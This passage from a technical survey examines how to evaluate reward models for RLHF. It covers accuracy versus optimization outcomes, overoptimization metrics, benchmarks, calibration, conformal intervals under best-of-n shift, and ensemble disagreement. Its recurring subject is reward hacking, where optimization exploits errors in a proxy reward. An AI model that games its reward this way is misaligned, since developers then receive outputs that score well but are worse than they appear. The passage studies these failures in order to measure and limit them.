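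A developer mostly wants to know which reward model to pick, and accuracy was a less reliable guide to that choice. In each comparison, Wen and colleagues ranked the policies optimized against competing proxies and took the reciprocal of the rank of the most accurate proxy's policy. These reciprocals averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A proxy whose policy always ranked second would score 0.5.

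The correlations are rough. The 90 pairs contain only ten distinct reward models. Another PPO experiment in the paper's appendix, with the same reward models and also without a KL penalty, gave a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61. A moderate KL penalty raised the correlation to 0.67. Flipped labels are also a mild fault, since they add noise without any consistent bias. When the reward models differed in their training data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well than when they differed only in the base model.

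### Equal accuracy, different damage

If the error is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, accuracy determines how much of any gain in score is real. Wen and colleagues work out the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form. For random pairs of outputs,

real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

At 75% accuracy, half the gain is real, and at 90%, about nine tenths is. The earlier Gaussian example, in which four fifths of the winner's score was true reward, corresponds to 85% accuracy.

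The formula does not hold for other kinds of error. The earlier reward model's only mistake is to rank one worthless output in a thousand above everything else. It orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly, yet best-of-1,000 returns a worthless output 63% of the time. The Gaussian reward model misorders 15% of pairs, but optimizing against it never lowers the true reward. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would therefore reject the Gaussian model, even though it is safer to optimize against.

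Wen and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this. When they used one of their ten models as the gold standard, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy as n grew. When they used another, it fell for nearly all proxies, although some of the proxies in the two groups had similar accuracies.

### Sixteen ways to build a test

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, kept the reward models fixed and varied the test. They took 14 publicly available reward models for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. For each problem a language model wrote 1,024 solutions, and the researchers recorded how the proxy score and the gold reward of the selected solution changed with the amount of selection. They fitted a curve of the form x(α − βx) to each, with x the square root of the KL divergence, which is the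 shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n. Calling the gold curve f and the proxy curve g, they define the degree of overoptimization as

γ = ∫ |f − g| dx / ∫ f dx

with both integrals running from 0 to the largest x. γ is 0 if the curves coincide. The name promises slightly too much, because γ counts any gap between the curves. If g were twice f everywhere, γ would be 1 even if the gold reward never fell.

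Still, γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in reward models' results after PPO. Measuring it takes over 500,000 generated solutions per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict γ with much less computation. They compared 16 test designs by r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight line through the test scores accounts for. With one of the two language models and a gold reward model as the standard, r² ranged from 0.015 to 0.877.

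| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.015 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.72 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.14 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.84 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.88 |

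RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics. People skip steps when they write solutions, so the human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the machine-written ones. A reward model can tell the two apart by length or style without checking the mathematics. The best designs removed that clue and took wrong answers from many different models. Their scoring was also stricter, since a reward model passed an item only if it scored every correct solution above every wrong one.

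Kim and colleagues warn against tuning a benchmark to γ. A design whose r² with γ was close to 0.9 had an r² of only 0.74 with PPO results, while another design reached 0.83. They argue that γ depends on the optimization method and its settings, so a test that fits γ perfectly may be valid only for those settings. With 14 reward models, the gap between 0.74 and 0.83 could be due to chance. Part of the 0.88 could also be due to chance, because it is the highest of 16 values and so subject to the optimizer's curse.

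The findings carried over only partly to other subjects. In a follow-up with nine reward models, a test with three correct and three wrong answers predicted best-of-16 results on programming tasks better than RewardBench did. On safety prompts, the test ranked the reward models roughly correctly, but the linear fit was not statistically significant.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Both of these studies replaced human judgment with a reward model or an answer key. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments in its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part of the benchmark is a set of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The other part has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 sampled responses per prompt.

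To test whether the benchmark predicted anything, they used each of nine reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They then trained nine copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the chosen responses, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of response pairs without using the reward model during training. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

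Plain accuracy on the human votes best predicted the final ranking, and the benchmark's overall correlation with that ranking was 0.77. Among these nine strong reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the ranking better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

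A correlation of 0.77 from nine models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues chose the best predictors after comparing many combinations of measures and categories. Individual predictions could be badly wrong. InternLM2-20B was more accurate than the smaller InternLM2-7B on the checkable answers, at 63% against 60%, but the policy trained on the smaller model's choices had a clearly higher Arena score, at 1204 against 1173. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the untrained Llama model. These policies were trained with DPO, and Frick and colleagues point out that PPO may run into more overoptimization and may need different qualities in a reward model.

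### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested PPO in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. For most items the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

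The new score predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt, all written by the same language model, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the evaluation tasks before PPO.

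| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 88.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on a Tulu model, high score | 68.5 | 83.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on a Tulu model, middling score | 55.5 | 76.2 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on a Tulu model, lower score | 49.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on a Tulu model, very low score | 6.1 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

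(The last two columns average different tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The reward model in the top row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and performed best in best-of-16, but training against it with PPO improved the policy by less than half a point. Reward models with scores from 50 to 69 all led to about the same result after PPO. The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but among the 14 that scored above 45, the correlation between benchmark score and result after PPO was −0.72, based on the published figures.

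The negative sign comes from five reward models that didn't match the training setup. Three were trained from a different base model than the policy, and two were trained only on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. They scored high on the benchmark but produced disappointing policies. Preference Proxy Evaluations and the original RewardBench ranked them just as misleadingly. Malik and colleagues advise applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. The experiment shows that the mismatch matters but not why. The result fits the argument by Shang and colleagues that nobody can judge a reward model apart from the starting policy and the learning algorithm.

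These PPO figures also come from the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any decline later in training. A developer without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Newer benchmarks

Later work mostly confirms that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the results of reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, and that the reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's answers longer and longer, while answer length stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

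*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with performance after RLHF, while a score that also checked the reasoning reached 0.95. Part of this difference may arise because the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Checking the reasoning is still promising, because a model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason will probably go wrong on unfamiliar outputs.

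*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences. Its developers checked it against both best-of-n and PPO and report a much higher correlation with the resulting policies than other benchmarks achieve. Such checks were rare in 2024. They still come mostly from the people who built the benchmark. (*RewardEval*, on the program of the 2026 ICLR conference, has almost the same abstract as RewardBench 2 and appears to be that benchmark under another name, so it doesn't add independent evidence.)

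### Labelling nearer the optimum

If the problem is among the highest-scoring outputs, the obvious fix is to label those outputs. Suppose a developer draws 64 outputs for each of 3,000 prompts and has people label only the highest-scoring output for each prompt. If none is a failure, the failure rate of best-of-64 is at most about 0.1%. Finding no failures in 3,000 random outputs would only show that this rate is at most 6.2%.

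The result extends some way beyond n = 64. The best of 1,024 outputs is also the best of 16 groups of 64, so it can fail only if at least one of the 16 group winners fails. That limits the failure rate of best-of-1,024 to about 1.6%, compared with 64% for the random sample. The method requires generating 192,000 outputs, which usually costs far less than labels do. The argument gives no guarantee for reinforcement learning, because the trained policy may produce outputs that would never appear in a group of 64.

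Wen and colleagues provide some evidence on where test pairs should come from. They sorted responses by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-n results, while pairs of a very good and a middling response worked better for PPO, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further up the scale. Taking test responses from the model about to be optimized didn't reliably help. Sorting responses by true quality requires the gold labels that the developer is trying to avoid collecting. The developer could sort by the reward model's own scores instead, but this would misplace the very outputs that the reward model overrates.

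The choice of test prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts optimization results. As Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases, accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of PPO results, though best-of-n was less affected. Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted best-of-n results on mathematics fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61, but its correlation with PPO results was 0.15.

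Another option is to test more responses per prompt. Going from two to five raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, and the best alternative to accuracy added another 0.02 in each case. Ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the number of comparisons was held constant, extra responses still raised the correlation for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

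### Reweighting the labels a developer already has

Importance weighting leaves the sample alone and changes how much each label counts. With the weights w = π/π₀ from the previous section, a developer can estimate the new policy's error from N old labels as

(1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) · δ(yᵢ)

For best-of-n, the weights can be calculated before any optimization. An output that outscores a share F of the starting policy's outputs has weight n·F^(n−1), as long as ties are rare. With n = 1,024, an output at the 99.9th percentile has a weight of about 370, and one at the median has a weight of almost zero.

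Nearly all the labels therefore get almost no weight in the estimate. By a standard approximation, N weighted labels are equivalent to N/(1 + χ²) ordinary ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policies. For 3,000 labels, that is 93 under best-of-64 and 6 under best-of-1,024. The estimate is correct on average across repeated samples, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off.

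Ackermann and colleagues used such weights to retrain the reward model, not to estimate its error, and found them awkward to use. To control the variance in their language-model experiments, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Their method beat ordinary PPO in a summarization task, with win rates of 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, against 59.6% for PPO. But most of that gain appeared without reweighting, since measuring the KL penalty from a more recent version of the policy alone raised the win rate to 67.5%.

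Computing the weights also requires the probability of each labelled output under both policies. Ackermann and colleagues note that this requirement excludes preference data from unknown sources. For reinforcement learning, a developer can compute the weights only after some training.

### A few gold labels and many cheap ones

An AI judge can label outputs at a small fraction of what careful people cost, but its labels may be biased. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that treating predicted labels as real observations leads to false positives and to studies that are too small. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by using a small set of gold labels to measure the judge's error and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate of an average as

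λ × (average cheap label on the large set) + average of (gold label − λ × cheap label) on the gold set

For any fixed λ, this is right on average even if the judge is biased.

Suppose λ = 1 and an AI judge marks 5% of 30,000 outputs as bad. People check another 300 outputs and mark 18 as bad, while the judge marks 12 of the 300, including 10 of those 18. The judge's rate on this set is two percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 7%. Its 95% interval is about ±2.1 points, compared with ±2.7 for the 300 gold labels alone. Using the judge's labels without correction would have given 5% with an interval of ±0.25 points, which may well miss the true rate because it ignores the judge's errors.

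The number of gold labels saved depends on how well the judge agrees with them. With unlimited judge labels and the best choice of λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the gold labels. At a correlation of 0.8, each gold label is as informative as about 2.8 gold labels used without the judge, but at 0.5 it is only as informative as 1.3. If the judge is poor, the original method can give wider intervals than the gold labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing λ from the data, so that a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

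The reward model itself can serve as the judge. With λ = 1, the method then corrects the average score by subtracting the measured average proxy error.

If both sets of outputs come from the starting policy, the estimate still describes only that policy. A developer can instead apply the method to the winners of best-of-64, which combines it with labelling near the optimum and gets more information from each expensive label. Rare failures remain a problem. As *PERRY* (2025) explains, the intervals rely on the estimate being approximately normally distributed, which needs enough data, and a handful of failures among a few hundred gold labels isn't enough. If the gold sample contains no failures and the judge never recognizes one, the formula gives a failure rate of zero with an interval of zero width.

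## Calibration and conformal intervals

A developer can use held-out labels to estimate the reward model's average error. Optimization selects individual outputs, so it would also help to know which scores to trust. When a calibrated reward model gives one output a 70% chance of being preferred over another, labellers prefer it about 70% of the time. Conformal prediction puts an interval around each score. Calibration and conformal prediction both rely on labelled data from before optimization.

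### Calibrated on average, overconfident at the top

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer scores d points higher than another, an annotator prefers it with probability σ(d). The reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, annotators should prefer the first answer in 80% of the pairs where the model gives it an 80% probability of being preferred.

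The usual summary is the expected calibration error, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula. A developer sorts the predictions into bins by their probability and computes

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|

(*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, extends this to upper and lower bounds on the probability.)

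Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every score difference by a constant T, which the developer fits on held-out labels. A T above 1 pulls overconfident probabilities toward 50%. *WildReward* (2026) used Platt scaling, a slight generalization that also adds a constant. It fitted the scaling on half of a benchmark and reports a calibration error below 3% on the other half. Some models need much more correction than others. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench for a baseline model and 5.2% for a reward model trained to predict levels of quality.

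Temperature scaling divides all scores by T, which leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same output before and after. In the KL-penalized solution, dividing the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying τ by T, which weakens the optimization toward the same outputs.

A low calibration error is also weak evidence about a reward model's error on the outputs that selection favors. Suppose a reward model predicts the chance that annotators would prefer each output to a fixed reference answer.

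| Share of the starting policy's outputs | Predicted chance | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 9% | 90% | 95% |
| 1% | 99% | 54% |

With ten bins of equal width, the last two rows fall into the same bin. The average prediction and the actual frequency in that bin are both 90.9%, so the expected calibration error is exactly zero. But best-of-64 returns one of the 99% outputs almost half the time. The outputs it selects have an average predicted chance of 94% and an actual chance of 75%. For best-of-1,000, the predicted chance is 99% and the actual chance is 54%, no better than the starting policy's. Finer bins would separate the two rows, but the calibration error would still be only 0.9%, because so few outputs are in the last row.

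Best-of-n sampling would not break the calibration of a reward model that was calibrated at every individual score, separately for each prompt. It selects on the score alone, so it doesn't change the mix of good and bad outputs at each score. Checking for calibration this strict would require many labels at the very top of the score range for every prompt. Reinforcement learning can break even this calibration, because it can increase the frequency of some outputs more than others with the same score.

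Calibration may also fail to carry over to new problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed. Uncalibrated reward models consistently overestimated this chance, especially for weaker language models. The paper's own method largely corrected the problem. For some of the models tested, however, standard calibration methods did poorly on competition problems unlike the data used to fit them.

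### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a reward model whose scores are on the same scale as the gold labels, a developer would apply it as follows.

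1. Freeze the reward model and collect gold labels for N outputs that it was not trained on.
2. Compute the residual for each output, which is the absolute difference between score and label.
3. Sort the residuals and find the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated miss rate. Call it q.
4. Give every new output the interval from its score minus q to its score plus q.

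With 999 labels and α = 10%, q is the 900th smallest residual. If q is 1.2 points, an output that scores 7 gets an interval from 5.8 to 8.2.

If a new output comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the interval contains its gold label with probability at least 1 − α. This is because, with 999 labelled outputs and α = 0.1, the new output's residual is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds even if the reward model is bad, though the intervals will be wide.

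The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled and new outputs would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one policy on one set of prompts satisfy this, but draws from two different policies generally don't.

Even with exchangeability, the guarantee is only an average over outputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has memorized 90% of the cases it will meet, which can reach 90% coverage by covering all of those and systematically failing on the rest. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far the true value can fall outside the interval. The earlier reward model is exact except that it overrates one worthless output in a thousand by ten points, so q will almost always be zero. The resulting zero-width intervals are correct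 for 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs, but best-of-1,000 returns an output whose true value is outside its interval 63% of the time.

### Best-of-64 empties the guarantee

The standard measure of how much coverage can be lost is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Wang and Goel (2026) point out in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that split conformal prediction keeps coverage of at least 1 − α minus this distance.

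For best-of-n, Mroueh gives the distance as

(1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1))

At n = 64, the first term is 0.936 and the second is 0.015, so the distance is about 0.92. Selection makes an output more likely only if it scores in the top 6.4% of the starting policy's outputs. These outputs make up 98.5% of the winners, and the distance is the difference between the two percentages. Subtracting 92 percentage points from a 90% coverage guarantee gives a negative number, so no coverage is guaranteed after selection.

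The distance bound is slightly too pessimistic because it doesn't use the fact that the intervals miss on only 10% of the starting policy's outputs. In the worst case, these are the top-scoring 10%. Best-of-n then returns a covered output only if none of the n draws is among them, which has probability 0.9ⁿ.

| n | Total variation distance | Coverage left by the distance bound | Exact worst case |
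|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 65% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 43% | 66% |
| 16 | 0.78 | 12% | 19% |
| 64 | 0.92 | none | 0.1% |

Actual coverage can be much higher. In the earlier Gaussian example, a 90% interval of ±0.82 points covers about 74% of best-of-64 winners and just under 60% of best-of-1,000 winners. Nearly all the misses are overestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error.

Xu and colleagues criticize total variation distance for ignoring where two distributions differ. Coverage depends on the share of residuals that exceed q, so it hardly changes if selection moves probability between outputs with similar residuals. Their alternative measure accounts for where the distributions differ, but it compares the residuals before and after the shift, and a developer doesn't have the residuals from after the shift before optimizing.

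### Weighting the residuals

Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore the guarantee by weighting each residual by its output's density ratio, the factor by which optimization makes that output more or less likely. The new q is the smallest value for which the residuals up to q carry at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new output, whose residual is treated as infinite because it is unknown.

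The guarantee holds exactly if the density ratio is known, as *CS-WCP* (2026) notes, and the same output would receive the same labels under either policy. Best-of-n nearly meets both conditions, since a developer can estimate its ratios in advance from the scores alone.

As with reweighted error estimates, a few labels dominate when n is large. Under best-of-64, the 32 highest-scoring of 3,000 labelled outputs carry about half of the total weight. Under best-of-1,024, the top two or so carry about half. One unusual label can therefore change q a lot.

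The new output's own weight can also make the interval infinite. This happens when it exceeds a tenth of the total weight, because the remaining residuals then can't reach 90%. In best-of-n, an output's weight can be as high as n, while the weights of N labelled outputs add up to about N, so giving every winner a finite interval requires roughly 9n labels. That is 576 for best-of-64 and 9,216 for best-of-1,024. With only 3,000 labels, about two thirds of best-of-1,024 winners would get an infinite interval, which correctly reflects that there are too few labels to bound their error at the 90% level.

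Wang and Goel propose capping the weights while estimating them, then aiming for higher coverage to make up for the bias. They tested this on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with a coverage target of 80%. Ordinary split conformal prediction fell well short of the target, while their method stayed close to it and varied less than competing methods. However, caps of 40 and 80 led to significant undercoverage.

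A low cap doesn't work for best-of-64 either. A cap of 10 removes 56% of the optimized policy's probability, which is too much to offset by raising the target coverage. A cap of 40 removes 8%, so the developer could aim for 98% coverage to be sure of 90%, but most of the instability would remain.

A developer who has labelled the winners of best-of-64 can run ordinary split conformal prediction on those instead. New winners are exchangeable with the labelled ones, so the guarantee holds without weights. Intervals with 99% coverage at n = 64 still have at least 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, coverage at n = 1,024, by the earlier argument about 16 groups of 64.

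### Tests from 2026

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal intervals to a learned reward model. The model, UARM, predicts a range of quantiles for the gold score, so its intervals can be wider for outputs that are hard to judge. The method uses held-out data to determine how many quantiles the interval must span. During reinforcement learning, it would give less influence to scores with wide intervals.

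Pan and colleagues tested the intervals on three public datasets of rated answers: HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). They compared UARM with 12 other methods, including ensembles and several kinds of conformal prediction. For each method, they ranked the test answers by uncertainty and measured the mean squared error on the half with the lowest uncertainty.

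| Dataset | Random half | Ordinary split conformal | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.544 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 1.345 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.159 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error each time, though only narrowly on the first two datasets. In these results, its narrow intervals tend to go with small errors, but the paper doesn't report how often the 90% intervals contain the gold label. The test answers came from the datasets, not from a policy optimized against UARM. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work and acknowledge that a severe shift during optimization could make the intervals less reliable.

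Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured coverage under distribution shift in *C-GRPO*, a method that uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a language model should generate for each training problem. They calibrated it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%, then tested it on increasingly different subjects.

| Test problems | Estimated total variation distance | Predicted minimum coverage | Measured coverage |
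|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage fell steadily, but by less than the bound allows. The predicted minimums are not strict guarantees, because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distance from a few features, such as how often the model solved the problems and how much their wording overlapped, and two distributions can match on those features but differ in other ways. The largest shift, 0.29, is only slightly more than the 0.25 that best-of-2 produces.

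Neither study tested coverage on outputs optimized against a learned reward model. Fayyazi and colleagues checked answers with a program instead, so they could recalibrate every 50 training steps on new answers from the current policy. This kept coverage within one percentage point of the target on each benchmark's own test problems. Recalibrating with human labels would require a new round of annotation each time.

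The closest test is a small experiment in *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-2-small to choose one of ten words according to a hidden ranking rule. A learned scorer predicted the reward from five features of the word. Unlike UARM, Range-GRPO reweighted the residuals as the policy changed, and it capped the weights. Intervals with a 90% target covered the true reward about 93% of the time during training. This is encouraging, but the policy had only ten words to choose from, and even the best-trained version picked the right one just 39% of the time. The coverage rate is also averaged over all of training and all of the policy's answers, so coverage could have been lower late in the run or among the highest-scoring answers.

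## Disagreement among reward models

Unlike calibration and conformal intervals, disagreement among reward models doesn't require gold labels, so a developer can measure it on any output, including the winners of a very large best-of-n draw. The developer trains several reward models for the same task (an ensemble) and compares their scores. The scores should be similar where the training data is enough to determine how good an output is, and should differ more where each model has to extrapolate. The spread is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

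### How to build an ensemble

The simplest method is to train the same reward model several times with different random seeds. Reward models start out as pretrained language models, so the seed changes only the initial values of the new scoring layer and the order of the training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses ensembles of five reward models trained this way.

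Resampling the data for each reward model adds some variety to the ensemble. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2, drawn separately for each model, so each model learned from about half of the data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also resamples the data, and uses three reward models to supply both the reward and the uncertainty estimate.

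A more thorough method is to pretrain each reward model's underlying language model separately. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Few developers could afford to do this with a large model.

Some ensembles save compute and memory by sharing most of their parameters among members. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trains three linear scoring layers, or heads, together on one language model. Other developers train several small adapters, which adjust a frozen model with few extra parameters, or switch off random parts of a single model each time it scores an answer. The members of such an ensemble also share any errors that come from their common parameters.

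Comparing scores across ensemble members requires a common zero, because preference comparisons don't determine which score counts as zero. Eisenstein and colleagues handled this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

### From spread to score

Suppose five reward models score two answers. Answer A has a true reward of 3, and all five models score it close to 3. Answer B has a true reward of 2. Four of the models score it 2, but the fifth scores it 9.

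| Rule | Answer A (2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2) | Answer B (2, 2, 2, 2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Minimum | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The mean picks the worse answer because one large error outweighs four correct scores, while the other two rules pick A. The minimum never overrates an answer as long as at least one member doesn't, but it rejects good answers that a single member underrates. Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

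Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

effective reward = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2β). Answer B's scores are far from normal, so the two formulas disagree. With β = 1, the full formula gives 2.2, but the simplified one gives −1.5, lower than any member's score.

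The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71% for five models, and by the same formula, reducing that to 10% would take about 200. They still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

### The Bayesian linear head

The main alternative gets an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector of features z, and a linear head computes the score θᵀz. Before training, the weights θ have a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Training narrows this to approximately a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights, with covariance H⁻¹, where

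H = Σ σ′(score difference) · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers. The factor σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid function. It is largest, at ¼, when the two scores are equal. The uncertainty of a score is then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the training data consists of 10,000 evenly matched pairs. In each pair, the answers differ by one unit in the first feature and are identical in the second. An answer with one unit of the first feature has an uncertainty of 1/√2,500, or 0.02, while an answer with one unit of the second has an uncertainty of 10.

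The formula can therefore flag an answer with unfamiliar features, but it can't detect biased labels. If someone reversed every label in the training data, the reward model would prefer the worse answers, and u would stay exactly the same. The uncertainty depends on how much the data varies along each feature, not on whether the labels are right. (The quantile model of Pan and colleagues is another way to get an uncertainty estimate from one model.)

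### When the members are wrong together

Disagreement within an ensemble also fails to reveal errors that all its members share. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 5, and every member has a learned bias that adds 1.0 to its score, plus an individual error of about 0.3. Five members might score it 5.6, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.4. The standard deviation is about 0.3, but the average error is 1.0. Pessimistic estimates are still too high, by 0.6 for the minimum and 0.4 for the mean minus two standard deviations. Adding more members with the same bias makes the estimate of 6.0 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 5.

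The relationship is exact:

average squared error of the members = (error of their mean)² + variance of their scores

In this example, 1.08 = 1.00 + 0.08, and the spread measures only the 0.08. Wide disagreement among members on a common scale means that at least some of them must be wrong, but close agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may all be wrong by the same amount.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its members share. For any answer, if the true reward were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Finding the shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as gold labels, or an extra assumption.

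The same bias on every answer would leave the winner unchanged, so the damage comes from shared errors that vary between answers, such as a bonus for length. Suppose the shared part varies with a standard deviation of 1.0 and the individual parts with 0.3. The errors of any two members then have a correlation ρ of 0.92. Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula for the number of independent models that J correlated ones are worth:

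J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five members are worth 1.07 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.09.

The bound for best-of-n resembles the earlier KL bound. If the error of the ensemble mean is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter v, the ensemble overrates the winner by at most √(2v · log n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With normally distributed errors and n = 64, the bound is 3.0 points for a single reward model and 2.9 for the ensemble of five. A developer who assumed the individual errors were the whole error would calculate 0.4.

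If a developer measures shared error using one stronger model as the reference, any mistake in the reference shifts the apparent error of every ensemble member by the same amount and so looks like shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose using two references whose mistakes are unrelated. The developer computes the members' errors against each reference and takes the covariance between the two sets, which cancels the references' noise. An exact checker and a separate judge model would be a better pair than two closely related language models.

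### Gleave and Irving's weak correlation

Gleave and Irving wanted to use disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. They trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, starting each member from the same pretrained language model. At each step, the algorithm sampled 16 comparisons at random and selected for labeling the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, this had worked no better than choosing at random.

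To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from it and checked whether the members disagreed more where the ensemble's predictions were worse. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference.

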